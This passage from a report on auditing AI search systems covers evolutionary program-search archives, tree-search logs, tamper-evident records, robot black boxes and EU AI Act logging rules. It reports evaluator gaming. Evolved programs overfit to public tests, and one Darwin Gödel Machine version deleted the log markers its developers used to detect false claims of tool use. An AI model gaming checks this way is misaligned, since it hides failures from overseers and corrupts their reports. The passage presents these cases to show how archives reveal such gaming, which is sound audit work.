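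Most winning lineages are short enough to read in full. In EvoTrace, the median number of steps from the starting program to the final best program was six for the mathematical tasks and four for the contests, although a typical run produced about 100 programs. The other programs were mostly dead ends. A lineage therefore leaves out most of what the search tried, just as the principal variation leaves out most of a search tree.

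A lineage can also make progress look more orderly than it was. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run restored something the same lineage had deleted, and that this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one case, the search changed a program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly it stops accepting worse solutions, from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back within five iterations. It later deleted and restored 0.99992 again. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that returned with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share that returned unchanged is therefore probably lower.

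The edit that last added an idea to a program may not be where the idea came from. The search may have tried the idea much earlier, dropped it, and added it again, with no sign that the model was drawing on the earlier attempt.

### The model's reason for an edit

Comparing a parent program with its child shows exactly what changed, but not why the language model made the change. FunSearch stores no reasons for the changes, and there may not have been much to record, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe their model used little information about the problem. They regard it as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain interesting ideas.

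Liang and colleagues report that archives in newer systems can also include the model's written reasoning and a short description of each edit. As with the written reasoning of other language models, nothing requires the edit to follow from this text. None of EvoTrace's six kinds of record has a field for the reasoning, although it made up more than half of the text the models generated.

Some archived programs contain comments that give reasons for the code. One EvoTrace program for the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, restarts its search 35 times, with the comment "increased restarts to escape local minima". Its child program restarts 25 times, with the comment "balanced restarts and run length". The model gave a sensible reason both for raising the number and for lowering it, so neither comment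 is good evidence of why it chose that number.

When a person steers the search, the archive can include their instructions. N-94, for example, records that the expert asked for a longer search. But to reconstruct his reasons, Liang and colleagues also used his activity log, his conversations with the interface's assistant and a summary he wrote afterwards, and they asked him directly when something was unclear.

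### What a change in score can hide

The comment about restarts comes from an edit that raised the program's score by 0.067. The edit changed four constants and deleted the last phase of the program's search. The lineage suggests that the edit caused the gain, but it doesn't show which part of the edit was responsible.

An experiment could separate the effects of the two changes by testing one version of the parent with only the last phase deleted and another with only the constants changed. If the first version gains 0.067 and the second gains nothing, the deletion explains the improvement. If neither gains anything, the changes work only in combination. The program makes random moves, so the parent and each version would have to run several times to check whether the whole gain was luck.

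Pelleriti and colleagues built a software package, EvoReplay, for experiments of this kind. They also had a language model sort every edit in the dataset into nine types, to find out which types tend to raise scores. Changes to constants were the most common. Edits that added or removed an external library, made the code faster, or replaced a central part of the algorithm were rarer but the most likely to come with a higher score. The model's labels agreed well with those of a human who labelled 200 edits without seeing them, except on external libraries, the type with the strongest link to higher scores.

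Two examples printed by Pelleriti and colleagues give another reason for caution, because the parent program in each had probably failed. One edit replaces a full sort with a faster partial sort, and the score rises by about 9.2 × 10^18. That is almost exactly 2^63, the limit for a common type of integer, so the parent's score was probably a placeholder for a failed run. Another edit moves the definition of a data type above the place where the program uses it, and the score rises by 9,248. A C++ compiler normally rejects code that needs a data type before its definition, so this edit probably repaired a parent that didn't compile, although Pelleriti and colleagues count it as tidying that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

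In both cases the recorded gain is real, but it measures the difference between a broken program and a working one. The statistics on edit types count such repairs together with improvements to programs that already worked. A reader could tell them apart using the error messages in the evaluation records.

### Repeating a breakthrough

A replay can test whether a breakthrough depended on a lucky answer from the model. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 events from the runs, gave a language model each event's saved prompt ten times, and scored the programs it wrote. In the median case, all ten programs worked, none was identical to the original, and the replayed score was 76% of the original score.

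The paper concludes that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. The 76% figure doesn't establish this, because it is a share of the whole score rather than of the gain. If a parent scored 90 and its child scored 100, a replay that recovered 76% of the child's score would score 76, which is below the parent's score. In one of the paper's examples, the replays reached 96% of the original score, but the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that they fell back to the parent's level. Comparing each replay's score with the parent's would show whether the gain was reproduced.

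The 36 events apparently include some that were not breakthroughs, since the names of the paper's four examples label one as neutral and another as a regression.

Even so, replaying a prompt provides evidence that a lineage cannot. A lineage contains only one child of each prompt, so a reader cannot tell whether the model would usually have written something as good. If nine out of ten replays beat the parent, the prompt and the programs in it explain much of the breakthrough. If only one does, chance is a large part of the explanation.

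### Was it the new idea or the constants?

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a run needed its later ideas. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program and a range of values for each. An automatic tuning method then tried 24 combinations, using the results so far to choose what to try next. The scores improved for 22 programs, stayed the same for eight and fell for six.

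They define the tuning gap as

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score after tuning the earlier program

A final best score far above the tuned score of an intermediate program suggests that the run's later edits contributed something that tuning could not. For 13 of the 15 programs compared, however, the tuned score equaled or exceeded the run's final best. In the most extreme case, on a Heilbronn task, the run finished at 0.521 and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

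The experiment found that an earlier program in that run's lineage could, once tuned, beat the run's final score. This casts doubt on any explanation that credits the score to a new idea in one of the last edits, since the earlier program lacked that idea. But the experiment shows only that tuning would have been enough. The run itself may have reached its score differently, for instance through a better algorithm with badly chosen constants. Finding out would require tuning the final program too. If it then scored well above the tuned earlier program, the new idea was valuable.

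Some of the 13 cases may also have been easy. If an intermediate program was already close to the run's final best, tuning only had to improve it slightly to match that result.

The tuned programs and the replays were made after the original run, but they can still test a claim about it if the claim predicts their results. For example, if the claim is that the new phase raised the score, it predicts that removing the phase will lower it. The claim that the model added the phase because it had noticed a weakness makes no prediction about the score, so running programs through the evaluator cannot confirm it.

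### Gains that exploit the evaluator

A program can also win because of a weakness in the evaluator. In the programming contests, the search uses scores from public tests, but entries are judged on private ones. A program that overfits does better on the public tests by adapting to their peculiarities, but does worse on the private tests.

Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of system and problem. In nine combinations, the public score rose from start to finish while the private result got worse, by more than 200 rating points in three cases. The paper's main text reports an overfitting rate of 30% or more for two of the four systems, but the counts in its appendix show three systems at that level. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

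The researchers could trace the overfitting because the archive preserved the source code of every program along the way, which let them run the programs on tests that the search had never seen. The archive's scores alone were not enough, because they came from the public tests, where each successive best program looked like an improvement. With only the winning program, the researchers could have found that it overfitted but not how the problem developed.

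Overfitting can happen without any single suspicious edit, but a program can also game its metric outright. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code and archives the versions. Its developers wanted it to stop claiming that it had used tools when it had not, and they measured this by checking for markers in its logs. One version scored well because it had removed the markers, so the check could not detect false claims.

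That version's score would have looked like success, but comparing its code with an earlier version's shows that the markers are gone. An archive of source code is good evidence of this kind of gaming because the change is visible in the code. But a reader has to know what the markers were for and have some reason to examine a version that appears to have done well.

Users can reduce such problems by improving the evaluator, but this often takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied specialists who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. An archive from their last run would show which programs the final evaluator preferred, but not the earlier failures that explain the evaluator's rules.

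### Automatic summaries of lineages

Few people will read hundreds of programs to find the important edits, so some systems write summaries. Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *GigaEvo*, present an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. For each program, it stores the code, scores, family links and results of every processing step. A language model then writes two kinds of notes:

- Insights describe a feature of one program, say whether it helps or harms, and rate its importance. One note for a geometry task warns that the program sets no minimum distance between points, which can produce triangles with almost no area.
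- Lineage analyses explain the difference between a parent and its child. One reports that the score rose by 0.19 after an edit clarified the output format, and explains that greater consistency had improved a model's comprehension.

The second example combines a measurement with a guess. Anyone can check the 0.19 against the archive, but testing the explanation would require clarifying the format, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the model's comprehension improved.

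GigaEvo puts these notes into the prompts for later programs, together with notes on how a parent's other descendants improved on it, so a mistaken note can affect the search. If the model wrongly attributes an improvement to the output format, it may change the format more often in later programs, and some of those changes may succeed by chance. The note would then help explain the later edits even though it is wrong about the edit it describes. A reader can discover this influence if the archive includes the notes.

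Khrulkov and colleagues report that GigaEvo nearly matched AlphaEvolve's published results on one Heilbronn problem (0.0364 against 0.0365) and slightly exceeded them on a circle-packing problem. These results measure the quality of the programs. They don't show that the search's notes are accurate, because a search can find good programs even with inaccurate notes.

### An interface for inspecting the search

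EvoMaestro leaves more of the interpretation to the user. Before designing it, Liang and colleagues watched eight engineers and researchers explore a run of about 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve's web interface. The participants had scores, code and family links, but struggled to work out the ideas behind the programs. One said, "There is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". The expert who later steered the routing search had been copying code into ChatGPT to ask what idea it implemented.

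EvoMaestro starts with a map of the whole population, coloured by score, with the starting programs at the centre and later generations in rings around them. Selecting a program highlights its lineage and shows the model's description of the last edit. The user can open the code, compare two programs side by side and ask an assistant to explain the difference, with notes on particular lines. The user can also write a suggestion for the next edit, merge two programs, or prevent one from having further descendants.

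By default, the interface flags programs that score at least 15% higher than their parent, though users can change this threshold. The default would flag many of the sudden jumps that deserve checking, whether they come from a good idea, a repaired program or a flaw in the evaluator. It would miss smaller steps such as N-94, which scored only about 1% more than its parent, and N-99, which scored about 2% more than N-91.

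The map of similar strategies normally groups programs by the model's descriptions of them, so that programs with the same idea appear together even if their code differs. But Liang and colleagues warn that the generated descriptions and explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and if the model describes an edit wrongly, the program will appear in the wrong group. Users can compare programs by their code instead.

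Twelve people then compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface, using each for one task with about 50 programs. On average, they rated EvoMaestro higher out of 7 for understanding (6.20 against 4.65) and usability (6.31 against 4.61). They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro, but rated their own success at the tasks similarly with both interfaces.

The tasks included finding programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator, which would have directly tested whether an interface helps people catch gaming. Liang and colleagues report ratings and comments from the participants, but not how many such programs the participants found with each interface. Participants agreed more strongly that EvoMaestro helped them locate code with unusual performance, with a median rating of 7 against 5. Like the SameGame ratings, this is weak evidence that anyone would notice a program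 that exploited the evaluator.

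## What must be stored for a search record to serve an audit?

A search program keeps what it needs for searching, which is often less than an auditor needs. AlphaGo Zero discards most of its tree after each move, and FunSearch discards programs that fail. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law review article on checking automated decisions, points out that logs help only if programmers made the program record the events that someone later wants to analyse. Developers therefore have to choose what to store before they know what auditors will ask.

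### Records of search trees

Each item below lets an auditor answer a question about an MCTS decision that they otherwise could not. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate all its random choices.

| What to store | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input state, exactly as the program received it | Did the program choose badly, or did it receive wrong information? |
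| Positions, and the actions that link them | What did the program expect to happen next? |
| Priors, including any added noise | Did the search neglect a move because of its low prior? |
| Value of each position, as well as the averages | Which positions made the move look good? |
| Visit counts | How much evidence did the search collect about the foil? |
| Actions the program removed, and why | Did it consider the foil at all? |
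| Search settings, including the rule for the final choice | Why did these numbers lead to this action? |
| Random seed | Can anyone run the same search again? |
| Software and network versions | Which other decisions could have the same fault? |

The program already has most of these items in memory. Discarded actions are the easiest to overlook. The database of Tug of War trees has no table for purchases that the action ranker discarded, so an auditor can't tell whether a missing purchase ranked 21st or last.

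Totals also leave out the order of the simulations. Suppose two simulations go through move A and return 0.4 and 0.2, and three go through move B and return 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The finished tree gives A two visits and an average of 0.3, and B three visits and an average of 0.6, whichever move the search tried first. If the program instead writes one line per simulation, with the position reached and its value, an auditor can recompute the totals at any point in the search and see when B took the lead, which Baier and Kaisers could not determine from a finished tree. If the program reuses part of an earlier tree, the auditor also needs the lines from the earlier turn.

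Other kinds of search need different records. An alpha-beta program should mark which of its scores are exact and which are only bounds. A planner that proves its plan optimal should keep the model and the certificate with the plan. For a search over latent states, the auditor also needs the networks, because the stored numbers can't be interpreted without them.

### Records of candidate archives

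An archive needs more context than a tree, because the search depends on a language model and an evaluator that may both change later.

| What to store | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Full source code of every program | What did each edit change? |
| Parents, and the complete prompt | Did the idea come from an earlier program? |
| The language model's raw output | Did the model write the code, or did later processing alter it? |
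| Model version and settings | Would the same model usually write something this good? |
| Evaluator code and test inputs, in every version | Did the program solve the problem or exploit the scoring? |
| Raw evaluator output, such as errors and running times | Did the program improve, or had its parent crashed? |
| Failed and rejected programs | Did the search try the method an engineer expected? |
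| Random draws that selected the parents | Did a promising program have no descendants only by chance? |
| Instructions from people | How much of the result came from someone steering the search? |

EvoTrace stores most of this. Pelleriti and colleagues justify each kind of record by naming an analysis that would be impossible without it. For example, they kept the evaluator's raw output as well as the scores, so they could see that replays often either worked or failed outright. For one circle-packing event, half of the replayed programs failed in the evaluator. With only scores, this might have looked like an unexplained drop in quality.

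### How much space the records take

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard a search record. The following estimates assume no compression.

| Record | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One game of Tug of War | 103,520 transitions, 200 bytes each | 21 MB |
| One Go move, visited positions only | 1,600 simulations, 20 bytes each | 32 KB |
| One Go move, with the priors of all unvisited moves too | 362 more numbers per position, 4 bytes each | 2.3 MB |
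| One minute of Stockfish | 4.2 billion positions, 16 bytes each | 67 GB |
| One typical EvoTrace run | 2.2 million tokens of prompts and output, 4 bytes each | 9 MB |

The 200 bytes per transition are enough for about 70 two-byte numbers describing the state, plus both players' purchases, the predicted chances of winning and some identifiers. Lam and colleagues report a total of 103,520 transitions and a maximum of 1,227 per tree. The two figures cannot both be right, because 29 trees of that size would hold only 35,583 transitions.

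In Go, nearly all the space goes to priors for moves that the search never tried. The operator can save space by keeping every prior for the current position, where users' questions usually start, and only the priors for visited moves further down. This adds only about 1.4 KB per move. An auditor who has the network can recompute the other priors. Leela's policy network would take about 436 MB at four bytes per parameter, as much as 13,000 of the smaller Go records, but the operator needs to store each version only once.

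Stockfish is the real exception. Its operator would have to keep only the top of the tree and rely on replay for the rest.

### What selective logging loses

Developers may still want to leave out entries that look unimportant. Suppose a program drops every move with fewer than five visits. In the earlier example, this removes C, which had only four visits but a better average than A. An auditor would see visit counts of 44 and 52 in a search of 100 simulations and could work out that four visits are missing. The auditor could not tell how many moves received them or how those moves scored.

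Storing only the decisions that ended badly is also a problem, because nobody can later check how often the same errors occurred in decisions that ended well. An error that occurs in every decision can then look like the cause of the bad ones. The Tug of War developers reported how often one error occurred in lost games, but not how often it occurred in games the agent won, so readers of their report can't make this comparison.

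An operator who has to leave entries out of the search record should at least record the rule for omitting them and how many were omitted. The auditor can then distinguish candidates the program never tried from those it tried but that were left out of the record.

### Why a replay can fail

Even with all these items stored, rerunning the search may give a different result. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that picks a random value based on how long it has been running, which depends on what else the computer is doing. They recommend replacing such sources of chance with a recorded seed, so that a program such as a lottery can be repeated exactly.

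A seed is not enough to reproduce a search that runs on several threads, which are parts of a program that work at the same time. A thread may avoid a move if another thread has just reported a bad result for it, but may choose that move if the report arrives a moment later, and the seed doesn't control this timing. A developer can make the search repeatable by using one thread or by recording the order of the reports and enforcing it in the replay, but either will probably slow the program down.

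Different hardware can also change the outcome, because computers round numbers and the rounding error depends on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different priors on two machines.

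These differences are usually harmless, but a search can magnify them. In the earlier example, A and C have exactly the same score, so a difference in the last digit of a prior could decide which gets the next simulation. C has so few visits that one more could change its average a lot, and from then on the two searches could build different trees.

Time limits have a similar effect. The routing program N-94 searches until just before its 50-second limit, so a faster machine would let it search further and perhaps score higher. The record should therefore include both the time limit and how much searching the program did.

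Language models also make a search harder to replay. They usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a prompt seldom gives the same program. A provider may also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If the model's raw output is stored, anyone can still run the original program. But without the model, nobody can test whether it would usually have written something as good. EvoTrace excludes runs that its developers could not replay, so it can't show how often replay fails.

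A replay that doesn't match therefore doesn't prove that someone altered the record. Repeating the search many times can be more informative. If B wins 98 of 100 repeats, the choice probably didn't depend on luck. If it wins 55, luck was a large part of the reason, and an explanation based on the one stored tree would make the choice look more settled than it was.

### Protecting the record from its owner

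Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to show events that never happened. Attackers who break into a computer often delete or disable its logs. A common precaution is to send the logs to a separate computer with restricted access. If the audit concerns the operator's conduct, someone other than the operator should control that computer.

The operator can also make changes detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the tree for decision 40, the hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The operator could hide this by recomputing every later hash, so an outside party has to keep a recent one. A hash is typically 32 bytes, and the outside party can use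 it to check the log later without storing any trees.

These measures protect an entry only after the operator has written it, so the operator can still choose which search to record. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone can rerun a program that makes random choices until it gives the result they want. Suppose a planner would pick the operator's preferred action with 5% of seeds. The operator would need 20 runs on average to get that action, and would get it within 60 runs about 95% of the time. The stored tree from the successful run would be complete and accurate, and an explanation based on it would be faithful to that run. But the operator would have made the decision by rerunning the planner and discarding the other trees.

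The remedy is to make a commitment before the decision. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope. The operator publishes a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, and can later open it with a key. For a search, the process could work like this:

1. Before seeing the case, the operator publishes commitments to the software, networks, settings and seed.
2. The operator runs the search and publishes commitments to the input, the tree and the decision.
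3. If someone challenges the decision, the operator gives the files and keys to an auditor.
4. The auditor checks that the files match the commitments and replays the search.

The seed must also be outside the operator's control. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing numbers from several sources, possibly including one from the person the decision affects. Commitments give full protection only if the seed determines the result. If the search uses several threads, timing can also affect the result, so an operator could keep the committed seed and rerun the search until it produced the preferred action.

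An operator may also refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the key. An observer would then know that something was wrong but not what, though a court could assume that the missing file would have counted against the operator. For secret programs, Kroll and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a committed program, given a committed input, produces a committed decision, without revealing any of the three. They admit that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. A search that runs a large network thousands of times could well be one of them.

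*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses similar tools for government records that must stay secret. Its design prevents back-dating and lets the public audit the records without reading them. It also supports accountable deletion, which matters when a log contains personal data that an operator can't keep forever.

None of this shows that a decision was good. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. A search could follow its committed procedure exactly while its value network repeats a bias from its training data.

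### A flight recorder for robots

Aviation has long kept records for outsiders to use after something goes wrong. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting robots and other autonomous systems with the equivalent of a flight data recorder to store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argue that investigators will need this recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

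*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Without a recorder and an investigation process, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what happened. An investigation should establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. A stored search tree could help with all three, for example by showing whether the robot considered calling for help.

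*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. Each record can include motor commands, sensor readings, sound, camera images, and a "robot decision code and reason".

The draft would not guarantee a useful account of a search. The field for decisions and reasons is optional, as are the fields for sensors and motors, so a box could meet the requirements for robot data with little more than times, record sizes and checksums. The reason is also free text, so the robot's software could enter a plausible justification. A better use of the field would be to store the hash of a search tree kept elsewhere, which would link each action to the evidence without using up the box's storage.

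The draft specifies a non-cryptographic hash for its checksums, which can catch accidental damage but can't protect against deliberate changes, because someone who altered a record could compute a new checksum. Winfield acknowledges in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and their format.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the stronger claim that a black box recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made an incorrect decision. This may be true of a robot that reasons by readable rules, but not of one that relies on a value network.

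Aviation also differs in how people may use the records. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain that investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. An AI company that expects its search records to become evidence against it has a reason to store as little as the law allows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

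The European Union's AI Act requires event logging, log retention and explanations of certain decisions for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law. A program that only plays Go or searches for cap sets falls under neither annex.

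The logging duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the *Article 12* page of a website that tracks the Act. Before the postponement, the date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review.

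No authority appears to have ruled on whether a search tree satisfies any of these duties, so the judgements below are analysis rather than settled law.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes the logs must serve, which are to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

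Saving the search tree at every decision would probably satisfy only part of this duty. Someone could scan the trees for impossible predictions, as the Tug of War developers did. But a tree doesn't show what happened after the decision, and without version numbers it doesn't show whether someone has replaced the network.

The EU AI Act does not clearly require a search record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. An operator might comply by logging inputs, decisions, outcomes and versions, but that log would not show why the system chose one option over another.

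A candidate archive fits Article 12 less well, because it records how developers made a program, not what the program did in use. It would be more relevant to the technical documentation that the Act requires separately. If the search keeps changing the program after deployment, the archive would also be evidence of possible modifications.

Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers (organisations that use the systems) to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An operator can meet this duty with a search tree by saving it. If a car planned once a second for two hours a day, ran 1,600 simulations each time and stored 20 bytes per simulation, it would produce about 42 GB in six months. A black-box recorder that overwrites its oldest records would comply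 only if it could hold all the records from the required period.

The retention rule covers logs, and a network's weights may not count as logs. An operator could therefore keep every search tree for six months but delete the network after an update. An auditor could then read the scores but not replay the search or test how the network would have scored a slightly different case.

Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Since the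 right depends on the system being high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for Annex III systems apply.

Suppose an employer uses a planner that assigns shifts partly based on workers' past behaviour, which could fall under the employment category. A worker asks why she got night shifts. The stored tree might show that the planner tried giving her day shifts and that this lowered the value of the whole schedule. That would be good evidence for an explanation, but giving her the tree would almost certainly not satisfy Article 86, because few people could understand it. The employer would also have to explain what the tree leaves out, such as whether a manager reviewed the schedule. If the lower value came from a network's prediction that she would miss morning shifts, the tree would contain the prediction but not the reason for it. The courts would have to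 decide how much of that reason the employer must give her.
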